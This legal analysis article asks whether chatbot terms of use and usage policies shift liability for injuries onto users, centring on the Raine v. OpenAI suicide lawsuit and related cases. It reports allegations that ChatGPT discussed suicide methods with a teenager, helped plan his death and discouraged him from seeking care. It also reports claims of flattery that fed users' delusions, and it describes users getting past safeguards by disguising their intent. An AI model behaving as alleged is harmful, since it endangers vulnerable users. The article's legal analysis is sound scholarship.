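# Can usage policies shift responsibility for unsafe AI behaviour onto users?

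## What terms of use, usage policies and model specifications say

Companies that offer AI chatbots to the public publish rules that forbid certain requests, set a minimum age, warn that answers may be wrong, and place the risk of using the service on the user. In the United States, families have sued some of these companies over suicides and other injuries that they blame on conversations with a chatbot. A company can respond that the user broke the rules. Whether that defence succeeds depends on contract law, the law of accidental injury, who the user was, and what the rules could achieve.

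In this debate, "responsibility" can mean legal liability, which is the obligation to pay after an injury, or the practical duty to prevent the injury. The two often fall on different parties. A skier who signs a resort's release may lose the right to compensation after hitting a lift tower, yet only the resort can pad the tower. An employer may have to pay for a delivery driver's careless moment despite having had little power to prevent it. Rules for chatbot users could likewise affect safety without shifting liability, or the reverse. A court might refuse to enforce a rule that prevents many injuries, or uphold one that prevents none because nobody reads it.

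### Three documents and the people they address

The *terms of use*, also called terms of service, are the contract a company offers to users of its service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026 and cover individuals outside Europe who use ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms, found the same text in place that October. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the contract for individual users of its chatbot Claude, date from 8 October 2025. Both companies treat using the service as accepting the terms. In OpenAI's wording, "By using our Services, you agree to these Terms."

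The *usage policy*, or acceptable-use policy, lists what users may not do. It is usually on a separate page but is part of the contract. OpenAI's terms require users to comply with it, and its *Europe Terms of Use* list it among the documents that "form part of these Terms". Anthropic's consumer terms incorporate its policy in the same way. The policies change more often than the contracts they belong to. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) on 12 November 2026. Someone who accepted the main terms a year ago may therefore be breaking a rule that did not exist then.

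Usage policies also reach beyond the company's direct customers. An *operator* is a business that builds a product on another company's model and offers it to users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to "anyone who submits inputs", expressly including the end users of products that operators build on Claude. A teenager using a homework app may therefore fall under Anthropic's rules without ever visiting an Anthropic page. Anthropic also requires operators to disclose that a consumer chatbot is an AI, and to follow additional guidelines if their products serve minors. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance*, written for organisations that connect their own products to OpenAI's models, makes them "solely responsible" for lawful use by themselves and their users, and requires them to take reasonable steps to keep what they serve to minors safe and age-appropriate.

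A *model specification* is a developer's document about how its model should behave. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Neither company's consumer terms mention its specification by name. OpenAI's terms "contain the entire agreement" with the user, apart from terms for specific services, and Anthropic limits its agreement to the terms and whatever they expressly incorporate. A user who breaks the usage policy breaches a contract, but a company whose model departs from its specification does not, on the face of these documents, break any contractual promise to the user. Both companies also supply the service "as is", which means without a warranty that it will be suitable or accurate.

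### The rules in 2024 and since

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) distinguished rules for users from rules for models. (Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which chatbots run.) Klyman called the rules for models "model behavior policies" and described how developers base them on the usage policy, by filtering out training material that would breach it and training the model to refuse requests it forbids. The rules for models also cover behaviour that the usage policy doesn't. For example, a developer may train a chatbot to be polite without forbidding users to ask it to be rude.

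Klyman's paper mainly counts the uses that developers prohibit. Klyman took an existing list of developers and checked each one's terms of service, then the licence of its main model, then any binding document that either referred to. This yielded policies from 30 developers. Klyman read each policy line by line and listed every distinct prohibited use, which produced 127 categories. Klyman then went through all the policies again and recorded a category as present only where the policy's wording was nearly identical. The results form a grid of ones and zeros, with a column for each developer and a row for each prohibition.

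As of April 2024, the number of prohibited uses that developers named varied widely. Anthropic named 69, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, the search company Perplexity 12, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi 6. False information and harassment were prohibited most often, in 26 policies each, while child abuse material appeared in 21. Only Character.AI, Cohere, Meta and Mistral named content that promotes eating disorders. Google, which had a separate policy for generative AI, restricted legal and financial advice and banned "tracking or monitoring people without their consent", but unlike OpenAI and Anthropic it did not prohibit political campaigning.

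These figures measure how specifically a company's policy lists what it bans. They are a poor guide to how strict the policy is, as Klyman acknowledged, because all 30 developers also banned unlawful content in general terms, and a general ban can cover much that it does not list.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since rewritten their policies, and both now name eating disorders. In October 2025 OpenAI moved to a single set of rules for all its products. The current version, announced on 21 October 2026, clarifies the protections for children and teenagers, the requirements for high-stakes uses, and the ban on using its models' output to train competing models. An older change matters more for prevention. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making operators wait for approval of their applications, and that November it stopped requiring them to register. It then turned to automated and manual monitoring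 for violations, which leaves operators with more of the work of getting a product right before anyone uses it.

Anthropic reorganised its rules shortly after Klyman's count. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), effective 6 June 2024, separated universal standards from extra requirements for high-risk uses. Its 2025 revision explained that the extra requirements applied when output reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of its changes as clarifications, but it also announces controls for when Claude operates physical equipment on its own, and a rule against abusive behaviour toward the models.

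Anthropic assigns responsibility most explicitly in its high-risk rules. A qualified person must review an individual medical or legal recommendation before it goes out as advice to someone who might rely on it, and the reviewer "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result. The requirement does not cover general information or wellness content.

### Clauses that put duties or risk on the user

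The consumer terms of OpenAI and Anthropic resemble each other in outline. They differ on several points that would matter after an injury.

| Clause | OpenAI, 1 January 2026 | Anthropic, 8 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 13, with a parent's or guardian's permission below 18 | 18 |
| What the user answers for | Inputs and outputs | Inputs, and actions the model takes for the user |
| Reliance on output | Not as a sole source of truth, nor in place of professional advice | Not without independent confirmation |
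| Liability cap | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Indemnity | From businesses and organisations only | From every user |
| Disputes | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days | State or federal courts in San Francisco |

OpenAI accepts teenagers as customers but leaves them to obtain parental permission, and its terms include no step for a parent to sign anything. Anthropic excludes minors, so a 16-year-old who uses a Claude account breaks its terms, if the terms bind a 16-year-old at all. For Character.AI, whose users talk to invented or imitated personalities, ConductAtlas gives a minimum age of 13, or 16 in Europe. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, also tells schools and families that Character.AI users must be at least 16.

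Most of the banned uses concern harm to other people, such as fraud, weapons or harassment, but a user who breaks a ban on self-harm may be the person at risk. OpenAI forbids the use of its services for "suicide, self-harm, or disordered eating promotion or facilitation". That wording most naturally describes someone who encourages others, and it is unclear whether it covers a user who asks about ending their own life. Anthropic's more specific policy gives "soliciting methods" and asking for instructions on hiding self-harm from others as examples of forbidden conduct, so a person in crisis can break the rule by asking the question that reveals the crisis. Klyman doubted that holding such users responsible was workable.

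Both companies also forbid users to bypass safety features. OpenAI bars them from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations" and repeats the ban in its usage policy. Anthropic's consumer terms contain a similar ban, but the ban in its usage policy applies only to users who "intentionally bypass" restrictions, for example by jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model ignores its safety training). Anthropic adds that running into a block is not in itself a violation.

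The mention of intent could determine the outcome of a hard case. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a question about overdoses is for a short story, and gets an answer the model would otherwise have withheld. If intent is irrelevant, the company can call this circumvention even when the user didn't know the safeguard existed.

The clauses on risk and reliance are broader, since they also apply to people who follow every rule. Under OpenAI's terms, any use of output is "at your sole risk". The user must evaluate output for accuracy and suitability, with human review where appropriate, and is "responsible for Content", which OpenAI defines as including both the user's input and the model's output. Anthropic's phrase is "solely at your own risk". Its terms make the user responsible for inputs and for actions Claude takes on the user's behalf, such as operating software, but do not extend this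 responsibility to Claude's written answers. Checking the output is a reasonable duty for someone drafting a report, but it is much harder for someone who consults a chatbot because their own judgement is failing.

A *liability cap* limits the damages payable to a fixed sum. Both companies set the cap at $100 for free accounts. A subscriber who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic. Anthropic's wording is also broader. OpenAI excludes liability for indirect and similar losses and caps the rest "under these Terms", which leaves room to argue about whether the cap covers claims with another legal basis. Anthropic disclaims liability for all damages, including direct ones, and applies the cap to any remaining liability, "whether in contract, tort (including negligence) or otherwise". Both companies say these limits apply only as far as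 the law permits, so users cannot tell from the text alone what they have given up.

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's losses. OpenAI asks for one only from businesses and organisations, to cover third-party claims over their use of the service. Anthropic asks every consumer for one, and the clause extends to losses "arising out of or related to" the consumer's use of Claude. Read literally, the clause would let Anthropic charge a user for its legal costs when a third party sues over something that happened in the user's conversation, even if the user did nothing wrong.

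*Arbitration* replaces the courts with a private decision-maker. OpenAI's arbitration clause covers any claim relating to its services, including claims that arose before the terms existed, though either side may use a small claims court. Users also give up the right to a jury trial and the right to join a class action, in which many claimants sue together. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration provider handles them in batches of up to 50. Anthropic's consumer terms have no arbitration clause.

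Terms.Law (2026), which rates companies' terms by an automated method, found that Character.AI's terms, as last updated on 27 August 2025, include an arbitration clause, a class-action waiver, a liability cap and release, and a one-year limit on bringing claims. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a mother who had sued Character.AI over harm to her son said the company forced the case into arbitration by relying on a contract that he had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100.

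Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states that a user who breaks a usage rule loses the right to sue over an injury. The stated penalties mostly concern access. Anthropic may warn a user, or throttle, suspend or end the account, and OpenAI may cut off access or impose unspecified "other penalties". A company that is sued therefore needs some other legal basis for using the user's breach as a defence.

### Contract and tort

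That principle could come from either of two bodies of law, contract and tort. A contract creates duties because the parties agreed to them, and it normally binds only those parties. *Tort*, the law of civil wrongs, imposes duties on people whether or not they agreed to them. For example, a motorist owes care to a pedestrian she has never met. A user who breaks a usage policy breaches a contract with the company. When a user or a family sues over an injury, the claim is usually in tort, and the court examines the company's own conduct or product.

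The tort claims that matter most here are *negligence* and *strict product liability*. In a negligence claim, the claimant must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused their injury. Strict product liability makes a seller pay for injuries caused by a defective product, without proof that the seller was careless. The defect may lie in the product's manufacture, its design, or missing or inadequate warnings. Lawyers still dispute whether a chatbot counts as a product.

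A contract can still affect a tort claim. An *exculpatory clause* releases a party in advance from liability for harm it may cause. The ski resort's release is an example, and the "own risk" clauses and exclusions of damages in chatbot terms are meant to have a similar effect. A liability cap does this partially, by allowing the claim but limiting the damages to a small amount.

Courts are warier of such clauses in an *adhesion contract*, a standard contract that the stronger party offers on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Consumer chatbot terms fit that description. Corporate customers may be able to negotiate more permissive licences, as Klyman noted, but individuals cannot change the terms. American courts routinely enforce adhesion contracts, but they have reason to look harder at terms in them that are both one-sided and hard to avoid.

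A company can also use its rules as evidence of how the user behaved, without enforcing them as a contract. It can point to the broken rule and argue that the user misused the product, ignored a warning, or bears a share of the blame. That argument does not require a valid agreement, so it could survive even if a court threw out the terms, but the company must persuade a judge or jury that the user's conduct helped cause the harm. The difference between the two uses matters most for people who never opened an account. If a chatbot user attacks a stranger, the stranger has not accepted a cap on liability or an arbitration clause, so the company's terms cannot by themselves take away the stranger's claim.

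## The defence OpenAI raised in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI filed its answer that November. It relied on several kinds of clause described above: those that require parental permission, ban self-harm uses and bypassing safeguards, and limit OpenAI's liability.

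### What the parents allege

The Raines say in their *First Amended Complaint* that Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for help with difficult schoolwork. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that the conversations grew friendlier and that Adam started talking about his life. By January 2025, on their account, ChatGPT was discussing methods of suicide with him, and by April it was helping him plan his death. They also allege that it offered to help him write a suicide note and discouraged him from seeking mental health care.

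To support this, the parents say that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. If the figures are right, OpenAI's own software repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued. The parents call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint used portions of the chats that "require more context". The company said it had given the court the transcripts under seal, which keeps them from the public. It added in December that the family wanted only part of this material to stay sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision. Most of what the public knows about the conversations therefore comes from passages that one side or the other selected.

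The original *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one over ChatGPT's design and one over a failure to warn, and two are for negligence on the same grounds. A fifth relies on California's law against unfair business practices. The last two are a wrongful-death claim for the parents' own losses and a survival action, which continues the claim Adam could have brought if he had lived. None is for breach of contract. Any contract OpenAI had was with Adam, so a defence based on it fits the survival action more easily than the wrongful-death claim.

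### OpenAI's answer

An answer is a defendant's formal response to a complaint, in which it denies what it disputes and lists its defences. It may plead defences that contradict one another, because it can lose a defence that it leaves out. An answer therefore shows what a company may argue later, whether or not the company can prove it.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, quotes OpenAI as calling the death "a tragedy" that, on a full reading of the chats, "was not caused by ChatGPT". Futurism quotes OpenAI as arguing that, to the extent the death had any "cause", the harm came "in whole or in part" from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT".

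Some of the coverage left out a condition in OpenAI's argument. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, summarised the filing as saying that Adam's misuse caused his actions. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT did not cause the death, but that if a jury finds it did, Adam's own conduct was at least part of the cause.

The words "in whole or in part" cover two outcomes. OpenAI would owe nothing if misuse were the whole cause. If misuse were part of the cause, a rule called *comparative fault* would reduce the damages by the injured person's share of the blame. For example, if a jury valued the loss at $1 million and put 30 per cent of the blame on Adam, the damages would fall to $700,000.

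Particle.news's *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* also lists Section 230 as a defence. This federal statute protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. The defence would not depend on whether Adam broke a rule.

### Six claims and the law each one needs

The reported defence contains six claims that a court could accept or reject separately. They depend on different areas of law.

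OpenAI first argues that Adam should not have been using ChatGPT without parental consent (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*). To use this as a contract defence, OpenAI would need an agreement that binds a 16-year-old and a term under which a user without permission loses the right to sue. Its current terms contain no such provision. OpenAI could instead use the missing consent as evidence of fault, but it would then have to connect the lack of consent to the death, for example by showing that the parents would have refused permission or supervised him. The parents could respond that OpenAI made no effort to ask them.

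The second claim concerns the ban on self-harm. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports OpenAI's argument that users must follow its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Misuse is a defence to product claims, and it helps a maker most when the maker had no reason to expect what the user did. OpenAI pleaded "unforeseeable use", but its written ban makes that harder to argue, since a company that forbids a use has evidently thought of it. The exact wording of the ban will also matter. OpenAI replaced its usage policies in October 2025, six months after Adam died, so the court will have to read an older version than today's ban on "promotion or facilitation".

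The third claim is that Adam got round the safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that, according to OpenAI's lawyers, he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's warnings. This is also an argument about misuse or comparative fault, but it is stronger than the second claim because it alleges deliberate evasion. It depends heavily on the transcripts. If Adam gave a false reason for a question and ChatGPT had no other sign of danger, the answer looks like the result of his deception, but if the monitoring system had already flagged dozens of his messages, OpenAI would have to explain why a false reason was enough to get an answer.

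For the fourth claim, that Adam accepted the risk, OpenAI needs a valid contract. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the company cited the limitation-of-liability clause in its terms. That clause protects OpenAI only if Adam agreed to it and had the legal capacity to do so, and if the applicable law enforces such clauses for this kind of injury. Tort law also provides a defence, assumption of risk, when the injured person knowingly accepted a danger. To use that defence without the contract, OpenAI would have to show that Adam, a 16-year-old in crisis, understood the danger the chatbot posed to him.

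The fourth claim is also hard to reconcile with the first. OpenAI argues that Adam had no permission to use the service but that its contract still binds him. Lawyers may plead both, but a judge who accepts that Adam could not validly sign up has less reason to hold him to the liability clause.

OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". This argument does not depend on a contract. OpenAI can use it against the failure-to-warn claims, by arguing that Adam was warned and ignored the warnings, or as evidence of comparative fault. But Claims Journal reports that, in the same filing, OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and they had ignored him. If that is true, he had done at least part of what ChatGPT recommended. OpenAI may still use this passage to spread blame to other people, but it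 weakens the argument that Adam disregarded good advice.

The prompts may also help the parents, because each one suggests that ChatGPT had detected danger in a conversation. ChatGPT issued more than 100 of them and still continued the conversations, which makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that it could not foresee the use.

Finally, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Because this is simply a denial, the burden of proof stays with the parents, who in California must generally show that the company's conduct or product was a substantial factor in the harm. OpenAI points to Adam's statements that he had shown risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT. That history could persuade a jury that he might have died without the chatbot, but it does not settle the matter, because tort law also protects people who were already vulnerable,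 and a product can make an existing danger worse.

If the terms do not bind Adam, only the contractual claim that he accepted the risk fails automatically. OpenAI's argument about the help prompts and its denial of causation never depended on the terms. The other three claims could survive as evidence about his conduct, though the missing consent would then prove very little. The Raines could therefore win every argument about the contract and still face most of OpenAI's defence at trial.

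### The family's reply

Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was blaming everyone else, and faulting Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". This answers the claim of misuse, because if the product encouraged long, intimate conversations about distress, Adam was using it in an expected way, whatever the usage policy said.

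Edelson also said that OpenAI had ignored the parents' main facts. As Davies reported, these include allegations that the company rushed its GPT-4o model to market without full testing and twice changed its Model Spec so that ChatGPT had to discuss self-harm.

Both accounts could be true. ChatGPT could have recommended help more than 100 times and also have helped Adam plan his death, in different messages or in the same one. If the transcripts show both, a jury will have to decide how much weight to give the recommendations when other parts of the conversation undermined them. Counting the recommendations would not settle that question. Nor would counting how often ChatGPT mentioned suicide, since a message urging someone to call a crisis line may mention it too.

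After the parents sued, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents limit a teenager's use of ChatGPT and receive an alert when the system detects possible distress. The controls matter to the consent claim because any parent who gave permission in 2024 would have done so without them. California law does not let claimants use later safety improvements like these to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court has allowed such evidence in strict liability cases.

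### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). California can place related lawsuits from different counties before one judge. Lawyers for seven other sets of plaintiffs asked for this on 14 November 2025, eleven days before OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint. Judge Stephen M. Murphy agreed on 3 February 2026 in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026).

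The order covers twelve cases. Five came from San Francisco (*Raine*, *Lacey*, *Enneking*, *Irwin* and *First County Bank*), five from Los Angeles (*Shamblin*, *Fox*, *Madden*, *Brooks* and *Gray*), one from San Diego (*DeCruise*) and one from Alameda County (*Jacquez*). OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and First County Bank, both clients of Edelson's firm, opposed it. Murphy recommended San Francisco for the joint proceeding and paused every case until a coordination trial judge took over. During the pause, the parties could not file motions over the exchange of evidence or continue their challenges to the pleadings.

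The petition describes eight of the cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* cautions that the petition is partisan, but its descriptions show what kinds of people are suing. Five of the cases concern deaths. The other three concern adults who survived and allege delusional disorder, two of them with suicidal thoughts. Only Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, were minors.

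The petitioners' lawyers told the court that they expected OpenAI to "assert the same defenses in all eight cases", but those defences would be much stronger in some cases than in others. Lack of parental consent is irrelevant to Allan Brooks, who was 48. The liability clauses are easier to use against him than against a teenager, because an adult has the capacity to make a contract. In the delusion cases, someone who comes to believe false things over months of conversation has not obviously used ChatGPT for anything the policy forbids. Against that person, OpenAI would need to invoke its clauses on risk and reliance, or deny that ChatGPT caused the illness.

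The features the plaintiffs blame also affect users who obey every rule. The petition lists a memory that stores personal details, human-like expressions of empathy, a tendency to flatter and agree, repeated encouragement to keep talking, and constant availability. All eight cases concern GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. In four of the death cases, though not in *Raine*, the plaintiffs also claim negligence per se, which treats the breach of a protective statute as evidence of carelessness. They cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

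In *First County Bank*, the victim was not the ChatGPT user. The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Adams was not a party to whatever terms Soelberg accepted. A separate suit on behalf of Soelberg's own estate is in federal court, where OpenAI failed to stop it, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Two courts may therefore consider the same conversations.

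In response to another third-party claim, OpenAI made arguments that do not rely on an agreement with the victim. A woman sued the company in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

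The San Francisco proceeding was still growing in the autumn of 2026. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported that four new private suits were filed there on 14 October, the same day eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI elsewhere. Tech Justice Law, the advocacy organisation behind the four suits, expected them to join JCCP 5431. One of the suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

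As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot user's breach of the terms defeats or reduces a claim for injury. No settlement or verdict in *Raine* appears to have been reported either. The closest a company's terms have come to succeeding is in the arbitration described by the mother who testified to the Senate, but sending a claim to arbitration only settles who hears it and doesn't determine whether the user is to blame.

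### Garcia v. Character Technologies

An earlier case got further on some of the same questions. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February.

Character Technologies opened its motion to dismiss, filed on 24 January 2025, by arguing that the First Amendment bars tort claims against media and technology companies over allegedly harmful speech (George Mason University, *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). That argument does not depend on what the user did, so it would protect the company even if Sewell had followed every rule.

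Judge Anne Conway rejected most of the motion in May 2025. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She allowed the product liability claims to proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The ruling gives the Raines limited help. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then allow a remedy, so Conway did not find that Character.AI was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. A federal trial court's decision in Florida also does not bind a state court in California. But the Raines can cite it as an example of a judge treating a chatbot as a product for some purposes, which is the basis for arguments about misuse and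 foreseeable use.

In January 2026, Garcia, Character Technologies, its founders and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle, on terms they did not disclose. The agreement came before any trial, so no jury weighed Sewell's conduct against the company's.

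## Whether an adult user has agreed to the terms

OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine accepted the risk of using ChatGPT requires a valid contract, and his age is only one obstacle to that. Six of the eight users described in the petition to coordinate the San Francisco cases were adults. Legal capacity is not an issue for them, but OpenAI must still prove that they agreed to its terms, and their use of ChatGPT does not prove that they did.

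### Notice, then an act of acceptance

Contracts form online in the same way as on paper. One side offers terms, and the other, who knows about them or should have noticed them, does something that shows acceptance. A signature at the foot of a page usually establishes both notice and acceptance. On a website, the terms are normally behind a link, and the button the user presses has another purpose, such as creating an account. Courts therefore have to decide whether the user should have seen the link and whether pressing the button meant accepting the terms.

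Federal courts in California follow the test in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. A marketing company had offered gift cards and free samples to people who entered their contact details. Two women who then received unwanted calls and texts sued, and the company relied on an arbitration clause in its linked terms. The court held that, unless a company can show that a user actually knew of the terms, it must prove that the page gave "reasonably conspicuous notice" of them and that the user did something that unambiguously showed agreement. The marketing company failed on both points because its notice was in tiny grey type near a large green "continue" button, and nothing on the page explained that pressing the button meant accepting a contract. The court noted that a sentence beginning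 "By clicking the Continue >> button, you agree" would have fixed the second problem.

Lawyers classify these designs by how much the user has to do. In a *clickwrap*, the user ticks a box or presses "I agree", and courts routinely enforce the terms. A *browsewrap* is a link, often in the footer, to terms that treat browsing the site as acceptance. Courts usually refuse to enforce such terms against consumers who did not know about them. Most of the litigation concerns the *sign-in wrap*, which falls between the two. The page has a link to the terms and a notice that some action will bind the user, but the user doesn't have to open the terms or tick anything.

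The Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc* (2025) shows how closely judges examine a sign-in wrap. Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription to ClassPass, which sells access to gyms, and went through three screens that each linked to the company's terms. On one, the notice was below a "Sign up with Facebook" button, where somebody entering an email address had little reason to look. Another had "By signing up you agree" above a "Continue" button, and the checkout page had "I agree" above a "Redeem now" button. The court held, by two votes to one, that she had never agreed, because "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". Judge Jay Bybee, dissenting, thought three notices and three clicks were enough and warned that "minor differences between websites will yield opposite results".

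Two months later the Ninth Circuit applied the same approach in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), a dispute over a site that sells answers from experts. The company had shown some customers a pre-ticked box beside the words "I agree". The court found no contract with those customers because the page did not identify any action of theirs that would count as acceptance. It added in a footnote that it might have decided otherwise if they had ticked the box themselves.

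*Godun* also limits what a company can prove from context. Someone who opens an account should expect an ongoing relationship with rules and look harder for them. This helps the company prove notice, but it cannot turn an ambiguous click into acceptance. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the opinion, argued in a separate concurrence that the court's precedent was wrong to demand explicit wording. He argued that traditional contract law lets a judge infer acceptance from what people reasonably understood, and noted that the federal appeals court in New York does so.

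Bybee's warning soon looked justified. In April 2026 a federal judge in California sent another ClassPass customer to arbitration over sign-up screens, some of which dated from about the same time as Chabolla's. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation* (2026) attributes the different result to tiny design differences, and criticises the judge for deciding what consumers would understand without citing evidence about consumers.

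The judge in the coordinated ChatGPT cases sits in a state court, which does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but the state's own appeal courts apply a similar test. In one of their decisions, *Herzog v. Superior Court* (2024), people who blamed a glucose monitor for their physical injuries had ticked a box in its app. The court found that they had not agreed to the terms, because the wording beside the box tied the tick to the company's collection of health data. Even when users tick a box themselves, therefore, whether they have agreed to the terms depends on the wording beside it.

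### Sign-up screens and chatting without an account

A court has now applied this test to the chatbot Grok. Austin Skaggs sued its maker, xAI, over the privacy of his conversations, and xAI tried to move the case to Texas under a clause in its terms. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* describes the 13 August 2026 order refusing the transfer. Grok's sign-up page had four buttons, for joining by X, email, Apple or Google. Below them was the line "Already have an account? Sign in", then empty space, and at the very bottom a grey notice that continuing meant agreeing to the terms. Judge Beth Labson Freeman reasoned that a new user would pick a button, see that the next line did not apply to them, and stop reading.

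xAI also argued that Skaggs had accepted the terms again with every question he typed, since the chat screen carried a notice beginning "By messaging Grok, you agree". This argument matters for people who never open an account, because a notice of that kind may be the only one they see. Freeman accepted that the wording identified an act of acceptance, so it was more than a browsewrap. But the text box was in the top third of the screen and the notice at the very bottom, with only empty space between them, so she held that users had no reason to look there. The link itself was also hard to spot, because its white words had no underlining and barely stood out from the light grey of the rest of the notice.

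The context did favour xAI. Skaggs had created an account, though he didn't need one to use Grok, and had repeatedly asked Grok about his health and finances. Freeman thought such a user should expect terms to apply. A visitor who asks one question without an account has less reason to expect them.

In October a second judge refused to enforce the arbitration clause against Devin Rose, a Grok subscriber who had joined through the same sign-up page. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026) reports that the judge adopted Freeman's reasoning and held that Rose "had no reason to continue reading" once he had chosen to sign up by email.

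ChatGPT's homepage carries a similar notice. FKKS's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable*, a law firm's commentary from 2026, quotes it as "By messaging ChatGPT, an AI chatbot, you agree to our Terms" and suggests that it may work no better than a browsewrap, because a user can type and send a message without noticing it. The Grok ruling suggests a narrower dispute. The notice ties acceptance to a specific act, as the Ninth Circuit requires, so the argument would mainly be about its position, size and colour on the particular user's screen. OpenAI already relies on its terms in privacy litigation. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that a user's claims "are barred because she consented" to the terms.

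An adult who sues over an injury cannot rely on the Grok rulings. xAI won earlier cases in which the plaintiffs conceded that they had seen the terms. In 2026, a federal court in California also enforced the arbitration clause of the game platform Roblox. According to the National Law Review, the court found that users had conspicuous notice that clicking "Sign Up" or "Continue" bound them to the terms. A company can avoid most of the uncertainty by adding a box that users tick to accept the terms.

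The company cannot add the box retroactively, though. In a lawsuit over conversations from 2024 or 2025, it has to prove what the screen looked like when the user signed up. KQED reports that in another case against xAI, the plaintiffs objected that the company had not produced a screenshot of either sign-up page or specified which plaintiffs saw which page.

A user who accepted the 2024 rules has not necessarily accepted those of November 2026. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed* also covers *Trimble v. Entrata*, in which a federal appeals court applying Maryland law refused to enforce an arbitration clause although users had ticked a box. The company had reserved the right to change its terms without notice, and tenants accepted the new version just by visiting the site where they paid their rent. The majority held that the company had not made a real promise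 because it could rewrite the terms at will. Other courts have been more lenient about updates. A company that wants to hold someone to a recent safety rule will be in a stronger position if it can prove that it told them about the change.

### Adhesion and unconscionability

If the company proves that the user agreed, the user can still argue that a term is *unconscionable*, meaning that it was imposed unfairly and is unfair in content. A court can refuse to enforce such a term. The lack of negotiation can support this argument but is rarely enough by itself, because courts regularly enforce non-negotiated contracts, known as adhesion contracts. The user has to prove that the term is unconscionable, even though the company had to prove that there was a contract.

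California law divides unconscionability into two parts. *Procedural* unconscionability concerns how the contract came about. A user can show it through oppression, where the weaker party had no real choice, or surprise, where the stronger party buried the term in a long document. *Substantive* unconscionability concerns the content of the term, which must be harsh or one-sided, not just a bad bargain.

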